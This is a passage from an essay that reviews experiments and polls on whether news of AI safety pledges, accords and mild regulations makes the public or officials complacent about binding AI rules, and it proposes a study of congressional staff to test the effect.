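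Economists in Germany tested this with more than 650 people in an experiment published in 2016. They told some participants about particle spraying, then let everyone spend money on reducing emissions. Those who had learned about the spraying spent more, apparently because they found the idea threatening. They may have inferred from such a drastic proposal that climate change was worse than they had thought.

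This is good evidence that news of a remedy can alert people as well as relax them. But that remedy was frightening, unlike a green electricity plan, and an AI measure could resemble either. A treaty that allows governments to bomb data centres would probably make AI seem dangerous, while a company's promise to publish a safety framework might make it seem under control. If so, the mildest measures would carry the greatest risk of complacency. The same would be true if people relax when they think a problem needs only a small solution.

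### Experiments on AI policy

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' pledges, safety testing or an international agreement changes support for binding rules. This is surprising, since governments and companies have been announcing such measures for more than three years. A few studies have tested closely related questions.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidising the use of AI. Reassuring information can therefore weaken support for AI rules. But the messages were about energy and sustainability, not about whether companies could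 control their models, and the positive ones praised the technology without mentioning any weak measure.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model had feelings. The study told some participants that the company had safeguards to reduce the risk of suffering, others that it had none, and the rest nothing about safeguards. Among the public, 34 per cent of those told nothing gave one of the two most negative answers about the project, compared with 60 per cent of those told that there were no safeguards. Many people evidently care whether safeguards exist. But the question was whether they supported the project, and someone who opposes a project without safeguards might still want a law even when the company has them.

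AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June, found what looks very much like crowding out. When the only alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose to ban data centres from their area, but only 38 per cent did so when the alternative came with safety requirements and other safeguards. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell further, from 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when it was mandatory standards.

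These figures don't show that the milder option made anyone complacent. Voters had to choose one policy from each pair, so anyone who wanted both a ban and safety standards had to drop one. The carbon tax experiments avoided this problem by letting people choose both. Mandatory standards are also a substantive policy, which a voter could sensibly prefer to a ban. But the survey does show how a politician could use a moderate proposal to draw support away from a stricter one.

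*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies set the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Having governments set the rules instead of companies added only about 3 points, and people in Brazil slightly preferred companies to set them.

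Because that preference is small, a company's promise might still lull someone who mostly wants AI to be safe, if it sounded strict enough. Respondents also rated proposals for self-regulation above the middle of the scale. However, trust in technology companies had no significant link with support for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding that trust works by reducing perceived risk.

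Americans may be too suspicious of AI companies for pledges to reassure them much. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 per cent said the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent said mainly to protect the public. Another third said they didn't know enough to judge. Four in five wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system. A government-negotiated agreement might reassure people more than a company's promise, but that would depend on whether they trusted the government.

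### Public worry and official decisions

Three years of company pledges have not persuaded most Americans that AI is under control. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say too quickly (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

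The poll is evidence against the idea that weak measures have made the whole public complacent. The measures may still have had some effect, because people might have been even more worried without them. People who think AI is moving too fast also aren't necessarily afraid of superintelligence. For example, Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A safety pledge is unlikely to have reassured him, because it would do nothing to protect his job.

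Public worry is also a poor guide to what officials think or do. President Trump opposed slowing AI down while most Americans thought it was moving too fast. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI, but 39 per cent said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. Officials have less to fear from worried voters who don't expect the other party to do better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also found concern in both parties, sees an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach.

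Unlike most of the public, officials also receive secret briefings, meet companies' lobbyists and have to consider the race with China, which fewer than half of Americans rank as a very important priority. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, although they were keener on government control. Most of these people weren't officials, but officials tend to come from this group.

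Support for strict rules can survive some exposure to the arguments against them. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults the strongest arguments for and against an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Afterwards, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work towards a treaty, compared with 81 per cent in 2024. Opinions formed after hearing both sides are probably a better guide to lasting support than quick poll answers. But these people were not responsible for the result, and a minister who supports a treaty in principle may still delay paying for inspectors.

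The biggest difference between the experiments and the lulling argument is timescale. Some of the carbon tax experiments took about five minutes. The lulling argument is about what happens over years, as agencies set budgets, hospitals postpone repairs and officials who remember the original warnings retire. An effect that appears within five minutes could disappear by the next day, or after the next accident. It could also grow, if a small loss of interest leads to a smaller budget and then to fewer people watching for problems. The generals who attached safeguards to the 1963 nuclear test ban were trying to prevent that kind of gradual decline, which no survey of this sort could detect.

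Researchers could run a better test by asking congressional staff whether they support the FRONTIER Act's mandatory audits, after having half of them read the September accord. If the accord reduced support, a third group could read it with a plain description of what it leaves out, to see whether that removed the effect as it did with the carbon tax. The researchers would also need to compare what the staff in each group had worked on a year later, because officials can keep telling pollsters that AI is dangerous long after they stop doing anything about it.
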